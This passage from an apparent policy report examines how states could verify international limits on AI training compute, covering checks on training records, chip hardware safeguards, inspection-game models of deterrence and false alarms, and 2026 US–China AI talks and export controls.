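error = distance between the two end points ÷ average distance moved from the start

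If the weights moved 10 units in both versions and the end points are 0.1 apart, the error is 1%. A stricter limit on the error catches more forgeries but also rejects more honestly reported segments.

The low-compute tests rely on the fact that a model temporarily fits examples unusually well just after training on them. Choi and colleagues found this in GPT-2 Small and in models from the Pythia family, all far smaller than today's leading models. On average, the fit to a training segment's data improved most at the checkpoint saved immediately after that segment, and the improvement then gradually faded. The pattern was clearer in a Pythia model with a billion parameters than in one with 70 million.

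To estimate how much of the declared data a developer skipped, an inspector can score each text by how much the model's fit to it improved during the training segment. The inspector then picks a score that, say, 10% of unseen texts fall below. If the developer had skipped all the declared data, about 10% of it would also fall below that score. If only 3% does, the developer skipped at most 30% of the data (3% divided by 10%), apart from sampling error.

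A forger could also work backwards from a finished model, by picking starting weights close to the final ones or crafting data that pushes the weights in the desired direction. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues propose that developers commit beforehand to the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the data. In their experiments, the tests caught all the attacks then known from research on proof-of-learning and used as little as 1.3% of the original run's compute, though they don't rule out new attacks.

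*SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking researchers' training runs, makes the commitment harder to evade. At the end of each pass through the data, the researcher computes a hash of the checkpoints, a short code that would change if anyone altered them, and records it on a public ledger. Once the hash is on the ledger, a random draw determines which segments the checker will repeat. The researcher keeps those segments and deletes the rest, which saves a great deal of storage. The drawback for rival states is that an inspector who became suspicious a year later could no longer choose other segments to examine.

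### What a small sample catches

Suppose B divides a run into 10,000 equal segments and commits to all of them, and A then repeats 100 at random. This costs about 1% of the original run. If B falsified 5% of the segments, and a repeat always exposes a false one, the chance that A finds at least one is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99%

As with the chip inventory, smaller falsifications need larger samples, which here cost computing time:

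| False segments among 10,000 | Chance of finding one with 100 repeats | Repeats needed for a 99% chance | Cost as a share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99% | 90 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 64% | about 450 | 4.5% |
| 10 | 10% | about 3,700 | 37% |
| 1 | 1% | 9,900 | 99% |

A single false segment can matter because B might join the beginning of one training run to the end of another, and only the segment containing the join would be false. Choi and colleagues detect this using the model's fading memory of earlier data. After the join, the model shows no trace of the data that B claims it saw shortly before.

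Repeating a segment can also give the wrong result. If a repeat exposed only half of the false segments it covered, the 99% chance of detection would fall to 92%. If each honest segment had a 1% chance of failing the test by accident, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 repeats would be 63%. A would therefore need to repeat a failed segment several times before accusing B.

One percent of a run the size of Grok 4's is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which a cluster of 10,000 H100s could repeat in about two weeks. Choosing whose cluster to use is harder, because Choi and colleagues assume the developer trusts the inspector with its weights and data, and B would not trust A with them.

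Baker and colleagues suggest a small data centre that both sides secure. A would supply and run the computers, so B couldn't rig the results. B would control the building's connections and search people as they left, so little more than a pass-or-fail verdict could get out.

If B trained on Huawei chips, A might not trust the results of repeating the work on them. One expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating an AI chip in software takes roughly 10,000 times as much computing. At that rate, repeating 1% of a run this way would take 100 times as much computing as the whole original run. B could instead convert its code to run on chips A trusts, but A would then have to allow for small differences between the two kinds of hardware.

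Even a perfect repeat shows only that the declared run took place. To conclude that B did nothing else, A has to subtract the confirmed work from the ceiling. This gives B a reason to exaggerate its declared work, for instance by adding to its code useless calculations that it never performed. Baker and colleagues consider such padding one of the harder tricks to counter. They also warn that training code could merely copy in finished weights hidden in the data, so an inspector has to examine the code as well as run it.

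### Six layers of evidence

Repeating a run is one part of a larger scheme. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, and argue that each could eventually verify compliance by itself:

| Layer | How it would expose a false or missing declaration | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Chips keep signed records of what they ran | Some chips have them, but probably not securely enough |
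| Taps on the network between chips | The data the chips exchange doesn't fit the declared work | Nobody has fully solved the analysis, and the strongest taps require redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors, combined with repeats | The chips work longer or draw more power than the declared work needs, or a repeat fails | Sensors could fit existing chips, but technical problems remain |
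| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report hidden or falsified work | Ready to use, with uncertain results |
| Interviews with staff | Employees contradict each other or the declaration | Simple and familiar, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Spies or intercepted messages reveal a violation | In use already, but other states can't easily check the findings |

A cheater will look for the task that inspectors do worst. If the layers together would expose 95% of false transcripts but only 40% of secret runs on declared chips, B can train in secret on those chips instead of falsifying a transcript. A second test of transcripts would do nothing to stop this.

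A network tap could keep only a sample of the traffic between servers, because those connections can carry about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a gateway that would capture and process a cluster's traffic in a way both sides could trust. The design addresses whether the chips did the declared work, not whether that work was allowed.

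Power meters are simpler, but A can't convert electricity directly into FLOP. Chips often repeat a calculation during training because this is faster than fetching the stored result. The repeated work uses electricity, but developers usually don't count it toward the size of the run. A could also compare power use over time with the pattern it expects from the declared work, though B might find a way to imitate that pattern in fewer hours. For small margins of error, each chip might need its own sensor, which would mean installing millions. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

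The layers that depend on people need the least preparation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft staff, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit an office the inspectors control. If every visit lasted the same amount of time, the employer couldn't tell who had reported something. But a state could restrict a secret project to a few loyal people, and this will become easier if AI systems take over more of the engineering.

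### Secure hardware inside and beside the chip

Chips with strong built-in security features could provide the most direct evidence. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could record what the chip does. Confidential computing lets an approved program examine encrypted data without showing it to either side, so an inspector could test a rival's model without seeing the weights.

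The UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety evaluations on existing hardware in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The pilot is encouraging for the exchange of test results, but it didn't test whether anyone could verify a training run if the government involved was determined to cheat.

Existing chips would probably fail that test. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop helped break an Intel security component in 2020, and that in 2024 Intel counted 55 flaws in comparable technologies made by itself and its competitor AMD. Engineers often can't repair hardware flaws after manufacture. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The US and China would also have to trust features designed by each other's companies.

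A separate device called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, could avoid some of these problems. It is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and enforces agreed rules. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work, or control which other chips the AI chip can communicate with. A sealed enclosure might destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Both sides could inspect the design, and engineers could add the device to chips already in use.

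*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years with a serious effort. Funding has been modest. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024, about the price of 137 H100s. In 2025, another funder announced $2 million to $10 million for several kinds of hardware mechanisms.

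A device that can stop forbidden work can also stop permitted work. In one design, chips slow down unless they regularly receive a new licence, so whoever issues the licences could disable a rival's AI industry during a crisis. Requiring several parties to approve any shutdown would reduce this danger. Baker and colleagues also describe a milder arrangement in which B issues its own licences and A can see every request but can't refuse it.

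### What a check of training can miss

These methods work best when a developer prepares a large set of data and runs it through a model in a random order. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, receives a score and learns from its own attempts, so the data doesn't exist until training is under way. The developer can't commit to its order in advance, which removes one of the main defences against forgery. Baker and colleagues think inspectors might instead check how the model generated the data, but nobody has shown that this is secure.

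A developer can also use inference to improve a model. It might have a strong model write millions of worked solutions and then train another model on the best ones. From outside, generating the solutions looks like serving customers. Chips in small groups with slow outside connections could generate them without breaking the bandwidth limit, because the solutions are only text. The ceiling still covers this work if A includes all computation, but a rule that applies only to the final training run would miss most of it.

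Inspectors could repeat a sample of inference too. Two computers may give different answers to the same question because they add numbers in a different order and round differently. Baker and colleagues think developers could remove these differences by using whole-number arithmetic and recording the random choices. They estimate that storing the questions and answers would add about 0.01% to the cost. But some questions would contain medical records or state secrets, and some customers pay for services that keep no records.

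Spreading training over several sites weakens any check of one building at a time. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each can together do at most as much computation as one site with 100,000. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues plan for the possibility that developers will be able to combine distant sites with little loss of efficiency. If they can, A must add up the unexplained computation across the whole country and monitor small sites as well as large ones.

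A cannot examine B's classified work, though it can measure how much computing that work could use. The sample declaration allowed B up to 50,000 chips in closed military sites, enough for a training run above the reporting threshold every quarter. Scher and colleagues would use more automatic monitoring at sensitive sites and give foreign inspectors less access. Harack and colleagues also want verification to cover classified work, using computers that both sides have verified and that reveal only a test's result. A military would have to trust those computers with some of its most valuable secrets.

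Logs and transcripts record only past training, so they can't show what B intends to train next. Shavit's scheme would show whether a developer had broken the rules in the previous few months, by which time the model might be finished. The developer could then copy its weights without anyone noticing, and finding the violation wouldn't undo it. More frequent commitments would help, because if B had to record a hash and a running FLOP total every week, A could see a run approaching its declared limit.

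### How soon the methods could work

Harack and colleagues judge that states can't verify rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could within a few years if they made a serious effort. Their summary of which agreements would become verifiable assumes five years. They think states would need to install simple verification devices in data centres and build at least one data centre that both sides had checked. They assume rapid progress in algorithms and efficient training across sites, so their forecast doesn't depend on AI development becoming easier to monitor.

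Baker and colleagues are also hopeful about the long run, because they could outline a plausible answer to every problem they identified. But an outline is weak evidence that a method would withstand an attack by an intelligence agency. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to circumvent the hardware layers until engineers make substantial progress, and they call for pilots and for experts to try to break the tools. The two reports aren't fully independent, because Miles Brundage worked on both and Harack commented on a draft of Baker and colleagues' report.

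*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* finds that most of the methods it considers need years of research, but that physical access can often replace them. Inspectors can monitor switched-off chips or check network connections without waiting for new processors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as ready to use now, though it needs many staff and can't provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a framework for AI audits whose highest level would combine short-notice inspections, hardware checks and continuous monitoring for deception, but the framework's designers consider that level not yet feasible. Two governments that wanted to check each other's training next year would therefore have to admit more foreign inspectors to their data centres, or switch off more chips, than they might a few years later.

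## Deciding how much checking is enough

Two governments that want an agreement soon will have to accept checks that miss some cheating. How much undetected cheating they can tolerate depends on what the checks are for. They might want to detect every violation, to detect serious ones early enough to respond, or to make detection likely enough that neither side tries to cheat.

### Certain, timely or deterrent

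In the 1980s, Reagan administration officials wanted verification that left as little doubt as possible about Soviet compliance. O'Neill (1991) objected in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* that no current technology could provide certainty for any agreement then under consideration, and that opponents of arms control could use the demand for certainty to block worthwhile treaties. Inspectors might also have to check every chip on a list to be certain of finding a single false entry.

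The Kennedy, Nixon and Carter administrations settled for learning of any militarily significant cheating in time to respond. The IAEA follows similar reasoning. It inspects nuclear material every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one weapon. Critics say that modern plants can enrich uranium faster than the inspection schedule assumes, and that a weapon needs less material. An AI agreement would face the same disputes more often, because the chips and time needed to train a dangerous model change every year.

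Under the third standard, detection only has to be likely enough to deter. The IAEA aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting diversion of the most sensitive material from a declared facility. No state is known to have tried to divert a weapon's worth of material from a facility under the agency's full safeguards. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that the safeguards then in force failed to detect. A high detection rate at declared sites is therefore reassuring only if a state can't easily cheat elsewhere.

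### Committing to a plan

Game theorists study deterrence with models called inspection games. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes them as games in which an inspector checks whether another party is meeting a legal obligation that it may want to break. Ideally, the inspection plan makes the other party comply.

Suppose that state B gains 3 in any month when it cheats and is not inspected, and loses 7 if state A inspects and catches it. B does better by complying if the chance of an inspection is above 30%. A loses 1 when it inspects and 10 when B cheats undetected.

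If A decides privately each month whether to inspect, it can't fully deter B from cheating. If B always complied, A would save money by not inspecting, and B would then start to cheat. In equilibrium, A inspects 30% of the time, B cheats 10% of the time, and A loses 1 a month on average. But if A commits to inspecting in slightly more than 30% of months, chosen by a lottery that both sides can observe, B has no reason to cheat and A's average loss falls to about 0.3 a month.

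*Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) calls it leadership when an inspector announces its strategy in advance and the other side believes it. *Compliance Quantified* (Avenhaus and Canty) also examines this in its chapter "Inspector Leadership". The inspecting state should announce how often it will inspect, but keep the dates and places secret. The commitment also protects the inspection budget in quiet years, when officials may want to cut it because inspectors have found nothing.

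### The least monitoring that deters

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a preprint, models a pause in AI development and combines the standards of deterrence and timely response. A leader, A, and a follower, B, agree to stop making their AI systems more capable while they continue safety research. Either can secretly resume. The result for each state can have four values:

| Outcome for a state | Value | Calculation |
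|---|---|---|
| It advances and its rival doesn't respond in time | 3.2 | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 |
| Both pause | 2.5 | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 |
| Both advance | 1.0 | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 |

In these calculations, survival is worth 1 and full strategic control another 4. The two states share control equally unless only one advances. The chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe is 90% if neither advances, 80% if one does and 60% if both do. Development subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

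Without monitoring, each state does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore advance and receive a payoff of 1.0, although each would receive 2.5 if both paused.

Suppose B secretly breaks the pause. If A finds out in time, it resumes development too, because a race is worth 1.0 to A and waiting is worth only 0.6. B then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If p is the chance that A finds out in time, breaking the pause is worth this much to B:

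1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p) = 3.2 − 2.2p

B gains nothing by cheating if this is no more than 2.5, so p must be at least 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32%.

A 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter B because cheating gains B at most 0.7 over complying but loses it 1.5 if A responds in time. If B tried to break out anyway, it would still succeed 68% of the time. O'Neill cites a 1979 scale on which American intelligence agencies rated a 10% to 50% chance of detection as "low" confidence. A government that worries about a reckless or badly informed rival may want a much higher chance of detection than deterrence requires.

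### The most that both states will pay for

Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of times a month that it would reveal a breakout in progress. The response window, w, is the number of months A has to find the breakout and respond before it becomes decisive. The chance that A finds out in time is

p = 1 − e^(−m × w)

With a window of 12 months, a 32% chance requires m to be about 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average.

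Monitoring costs each state 27 × m in the example. A state that refuses the agreement gets 1.0 from the race, so it will pay no more than 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 for monitoring. This limits m to about 0.056. With a 12-month window, the standards compare as follows:

| Chance of finding a breakout in time | Findings per month (m) | Cost to each state | Would both agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 0.032 | 0.9 | Yes |
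| 49% | 0.056 | 1.5 | Only just |
| 90% | 0.192 | 5.2 | No |
| 99% | 0.384 | 10.4 | No |

In this example, a government that insisted on the IAEA's 90% standard would get no agreement, because the monitoring would cost more than three times what each side gains from the pause.

### The response window shrinks

At the start of the pause, B is six months behind A but would need 12 months to catch up. Gan assumes that most of B's early progress comes from ideas that spread from A. As B closes the gap, it has less to learn from A and must rely more on its own slower research.

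Both sides keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their compute every six months. The capability gap stays the same, but the later B breaks the pause, the more compute it has to catch up with.

| Month of the pause | Months B needs to catch up | Findings per month needed to deter B | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
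| 12 | 8.61 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Cooperation holds until month 18.9, when B would need 6.89 months to catch up. After that, the monitoring needed to deter B costs so much that both states would rather race. A fixed deadline for detection also becomes inadequate as the pause continues. If A needs ten months to discover a breakout, it can respond in time at the start, but a year later B would overtake it before A found out.

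The date depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Cooperation holds until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't begin |
| A needs two months to restart development | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| B also matches A's safety research | Month 25.5 |

The model covers a planned pause of 36 months. At month 31.8, the time left in the pause equals the time B needs to catch up, so the scheduled restart would overtake a later breakout. Matching safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and so more valuable to both sides.

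The states could also make the window shrink more slowly by limiting new chips, since in the model it shrinks only because compute grows. Gan takes that growth as given. The model also assumes that capability research stops, so progress in algorithms could make the window shrink faster than the model predicts. Barnett expects that governments would need to restrict some AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. Such restrictions would be harder to check than a limit on chips.

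### When the rivals are close

A smaller gap leaves less time to respond. If B is still six months behind but has as much compute as A and learns nothing from A, B can catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring B then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. No agreement is possible at the original monitoring cost, but one could at least begin if that cost were halved.

If two states are equally capable, a secret advance immediately puts one of them ahead. Monitoring can't deter this if even the smallest lead is decisive. If a decisive lead equals 12 months of full-speed progress, cooperation can hold until month 12.4, but if six months is enough, cooperation can't begin. The rivals therefore have to judge both how large the current gap is and how soon a lead would become dangerous.

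### Assumptions behind the dates

Gan acknowledges that there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control, and changing them can reverse the result. If control were worth 2 instead of 4, breaking the pause would be worth 1.6, the same as keeping it, and the states would need no monitoring. If control were worth 8, A would need a 50% chance of timely detection, and cooperation would hold only until about month 11.

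The result also depends on the risk of catastrophe, which is 40% in the example if both states race. But in the simulation that supplies the catch-up times, the risk is 80% for a race and 2.3% for a completed 36-month pause. With those figures, A would at first rather let B advance than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to resume isn't credible. Safety research makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, and at the original monitoring cost the agreement can then hold only until month 10.4.

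The model also assumes that being overtaken is decisive. But in the same simulation, if B breaks out at the start and A waits until the pause ends, A still reaches the final stage of AI development first, so B benefits from breaking out only if it can exploit a temporary lead.

The monitoring cost of 27 leaves out the danger that inspections reveal military secrets, the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. Suppose that each unit of monitoring also does s worth of damage to a state's security. The upper bound becomes

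most monitoring both will accept = 1.5 / (27 + s)

If the damage is the same whether a state complies or cheats, the least monitoring that deters stays where it was. The range between the two bounds therefore narrows from above:

| Security cost (s) | Most findings per month both will accept | Response window needed | Cooperation holds until about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.056 | 6.9 months | Month 19 |
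| 5 | 0.047 | 8.2 months | Month 14 |
| 10 | 0.041 | 9.4 months | Month 9 |
| 25 | 0.029 | 13.3 months | It can't begin |

A security cost of about 20, three-quarters of the direct cost, is enough to prevent an agreement. Because both states must agree, the one with more to hide sets the limit. Inspection methods that reveal less can therefore make a longer agreement possible even if they find no more cheating. Baker similarly considers it essential to prepare for an AI treaty by developing secure inspection methods that protect private data.

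### When an honest state fails a check

In Gan's model, every finding of a violation is correct. A real check can also flag an honest state, for instance because a technician replaced faulty chips without updating the inventory. O'Neill points out that a detection rate alone is little help in judging a check, because an inspector who accused everyone would catch every cheat.

If 5% of states cheat, and a check flags 60% of cheating states and 10% of honest ones, then out of 1,000 states it will flag 30 of the 50 that cheat and 95 of the 950 that are honest. Only 30 of the 125 flagged states, or 24%, are cheating.

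If A treated every flag as proof, it would usually end the agreement by mistake. The risk of false alarms would also make the pause less valuable from the start. If false alarms came once every 100 months on average, there would be a 30% chance of at least one during a 36-month pause. If the first one restarted the race, the pause would be worth about 2.05 instead of 2.5, and each state would be willing to pay about 30% less for monitoring.

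A better check can produce less convincing flags. O'Neill gives an example in which an old check flags 30% of violators and 20% of innocent states, while a new one flags 76% and 10%. The inspected state knows about the improvement, so the chance that it cheats falls from 53% to 12%. As a result, the chance that a flagged state has cheated also falls, from 63% to 50%. The new check is still much better for the inspector because it deters most of the cheating, but a government that judged the checks by how conclusive their flags were would choose the old one.

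### From a flag to a response

Further checks after an anomaly can separate most of the honest states from those that are cheating. Baker explains that when an inspection finds a significant anomaly, the IAEA normally begins by asking the state to clarify it. The agency can also request more information, repeat its measurements or ask for a special inspection with wider access. If it reports a serious case to the United Nations, governments decide what to do.

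Suppose that each further step clears 80% of the honest states still under suspicion, but also wrongly clears 10% of the cheats. The numbers from the example then change as follows:

| Stage | Cheats under suspicion | Honest states under suspicion | Chance that a suspect is cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flag | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| After an explanation | 27 | 19 | 59% |
| After a special inspection | 24 | 4 | 86% |

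The process catches about 24 of the original 50 cheats and wrongly accuses 4 of the 950 honest states. But these figures hold only if the steps err for unrelated reasons. An honest state with poor records might fail all three steps, much as missing records kept Iraq under suspicion.

The strength of A's response should depend on the evidence. A question does little harm if B is honest, so A can ask one when the chance of cheating is 24%. Restarting a large training run could end the agreement. If a mistaken restart would cause twice as much harm as a justified one would prevent, A should restart only if the chance of cheating is above 67%. In this example, A should therefore wait for the special inspection.

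But waiting uses up the response window. For 60 of the 132 states under the IAEA's stronger agreements, the agency was still evaluating whether they had undeclared nuclear material or activities when it reported on 2021. An AI agreement would need strict deadlines. In Gan's example, a delay of one month before A can restart shortens the period of cooperation from 18.9 months to 14.8. Two governments might therefore agree on a schedule like this:

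| Deadline after a flag | What B must do | What A may do |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | Explain the discrepancy and supply records | Continue its pause |
| 21 days | Admit inspectors and switch off the suspected cluster | Prepare to restart |
| 30 days | Resolve the remaining questions | Resume some training if B refuses access or the inspectors confirm a breach |

Switching off the cluster protects A during the investigation, because B can't use those chips to advance. An honest B would lose some computing time, so the agreement could require A to compensate B if the suspicion proved false. That would also discourage A from raising weak suspicions to disrupt B's industry.

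If the flag concerns a possible secret site, B might deny having a cluster to switch off. Inspectors would then need the right to visit places B hasn't declared. Under the IAEA's stronger agreements, inspectors can visit a wide range of nuclear-related places on 24 hours' notice and, with some limits, take samples elsewhere. The agency can also report a state for refusing a special inspection, without proving that it cheated. Without a similar rule for AI, B could stall the investigation at the first stage until it finished its secret training run.

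## Starting an exchange between the United States and China

By early December 2026, the United States and China had a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, a dialogue on AI risks and an unwritten understanding about military AI. They had not agreed to anything that would need inspectors or deadlines of the kind described above.

### What the two governments say they have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They published no agreement and didn't hold a second round before President Biden left office. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

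Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 revived the talks. China then confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compared the two governments' summaries of the visit and found that the American one emphasized deals and the Chinese one a doctrine.

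Trade negotiators have led the AI talks since then. Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September to discuss trade and AI. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

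A few days later in Washington, Trump and Xi approved the incident channel and further rounds of the dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's announcement, and *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the Chinese foreign ministry's view. Bessent added details in a speech on 10 November, covered in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (The Straits Times) gives Bessent's account of the meeting, and Global Times (2026) gives the Chinese one.

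| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | Inter-governmental dialogue on AI |
| Purpose | Guard against shared risks, prevent misunderstanding and compare ways of testing models before release | Exchange views on risks and benefits, with the UN as the main forum for global rules |
| Incidents | A direct channel for reporting serious incidents | A channel for AI-related incidents |
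| Military AI | No major military operation without a human involved | Xi called for AI to remain under human control, without specific mention of the military |

The accounts differ most on military AI. Bessent called the understanding on military AI one of the trip's main achievements, but no written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments would also have to decide which operations count as major, because until they do, either side could break the understanding without the other being able to prove it.

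Public statements also don't specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out.

Taiwan's United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the next dialogue in its report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. No account of that meeting appears to have come out by early December, so it may have been postponed or taken place without publicity.

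None of these accounts mentions an exchange of chip numbers, data centre lists or training plans. Officials could have traded some figures in private, but neither government has said they did.

### What each side wants from the talks

Bessent wants the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". In May he said he didn't think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He wanted to base the guardrails on American practices and values and then spread them to the rest of the world.

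Some former American officials support the talks because Washington could gain insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, they told Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. That possibility should make Beijing cautious. Before the September summit, Chinese commentators suspected that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead, and they expected it to tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway, according to Asia Times (2026). A China Daily editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), welcomed dialogue in November but accused the US of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation while restricting technology exports.

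Neither side is offering to slow AI development. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the US opposes anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, and Bessent says American laboratories must keep their lead. Xi's reported remarks there were about keeping AI safe and under control, not building it more slowly. An exchange that depended on a pause would therefore have little chance at present.

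Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubts that the two governments can do much more than they did in September. According to VOA, he told a panel that the US is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure. His doubt fits the record so far, since the two sides have agreed only on steps that require them to give up almost nothing.

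Other specialists who spoke to VOA proposed modest next steps. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would begin with a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the incident channel to focus on events that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel is much better suited to accidents, because a government that ordered an attack has no reason to report it.

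In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) observes that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. He suggests that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent's plan to compare testing practices is a start on this, and neither government would have to reveal how many chips it has.

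### Why export controls discourage honesty

The US tries to limit how much computing power China can obtain, and a truthful Chinese declaration would help it do so. This makes chips harder to discuss than missiles were. The Soviet Union didn't buy its missiles from the US, so an accurate list of them couldn't lead Washington to cut off the supply.

American rules bar the sale of the most advanced chips to China. Nvidia's H200 is the best chip that Chinese companies can buy with a licence, and Bessent says they have ordered few because China is trying to develop its own. Many Chinese companies have instead rented better chips in Southeast Asian data centres. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued rules to restrict this remote access. Caixin reported on 24 November that the US had also added Megaspeed and other Southeast Asian companies to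 its export blacklist, including one linked to the Chinese firm Alibaba.

Beijing called the remote-access rule "economic coercion", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. China's commerce ministry said the rules on overseas computing and advanced semiconductors were an attempt to suppress Chinese AI, HK01 reported in *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑*.

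A full declaration would show the US what to restrict next. If China listed the data centres and dealers behind its rented and smuggled chips, American officials could use that information to blacklist customers and prosecute smugglers.

A total alone can also reveal smuggling. Suppose State B declares 2.5 million H100-equivalents on its territory, and State A knows that B's factories and legal imports can account for only 1.8 million. A can infer that the other 700,000 were smuggled, even if B names no suppliers. Rounding the total to the nearest 100,000 would hardly hide the gap.

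The cost of honesty can be estimated with invented probabilities. In the sample declaration, B's companies rent 400,000 chips abroad. Suppose there is a 30% chance that A will cut off all of them if B says nothing, and a 60% chance if B declares them. By declaring them, B loses on average

(0.6 − 0.3) × 400,000 = 120,000 chips

With that many H100s, B could finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in about four months. B will declare them only if it expects something more valuable in return.

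Once A has restricted remote access, B has less to lose by admitting to past rentals. If there is a 90% chance that A would cut off access to the chips anyway, and a 95% chance after a declaration, the expected loss from declaring falls to 20,000 chips. But a company that kept renting through a front company would now be breaking American rules, and a declaration could expose both the front company and the data centre that served it. The new rule may therefore make China more willing to disclose its old rentals but less willing to disclose any that continue.

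Each government could do something to lower this cost, but none of the options is easy:

- **Withhold the source of the chips.** B would declare the number and generation of its chips but not where it got them. This protects individual dealers, though A can still estimate the total amount of smuggling.
- **Restrict the use of the data.** A would promise not to use B's declaration to enforce export controls. B couldn't easily tell whether A had kept this promise, because A could claim to have found a smuggler through its own spies.
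- **Exempt older chips.** A would agree not to punish B's companies for chips they installed before a certain date. A probably can't recover most of those chips anyway, but smugglers might expect another exemption later.
- **Offer chips in return.** A would grant licences to sites that B declares fully. If Bessent is right about the weak demand for H200s, licences for them would buy little honesty, and the US would be reluctant to offer anything better.

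An exemption for older chips seems the most useful of these, because B could include them in its total without giving A a reason to seize them or impose penalties. The exemption would need support in Congress, which may be hard to get while lawmakers are pressing for tighter controls.

The US also has reason to withhold information, because a detailed declaration of its planned data centres could help Beijing judge which supply restrictions would hurt most. China controls much of the world's supply of rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics, and Washington accuses it of breaking its promise to supply American companies.

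### A possible order of steps

The two governments could start with matters that export controls barely affect and leave chip numbers until later. The sequence below draws on evidence from arms control, verification research and the talks so far, but neither government has proposed it.

| Step | Gain | Main risk | Sign of failure | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Incident notices | The victim can tell an accident from an attack | A notice reveals weak defences | The victim discovers a serious accident that the other side knew about and didn't report | Both sides answer practice alerts on time and report real incidents |
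| 2. Shared definitions | Both sides' figures mean the same thing | Officials use disputes over wording to delay | No agreed text after six months | Both sides calculate the same total from the same test inventory |
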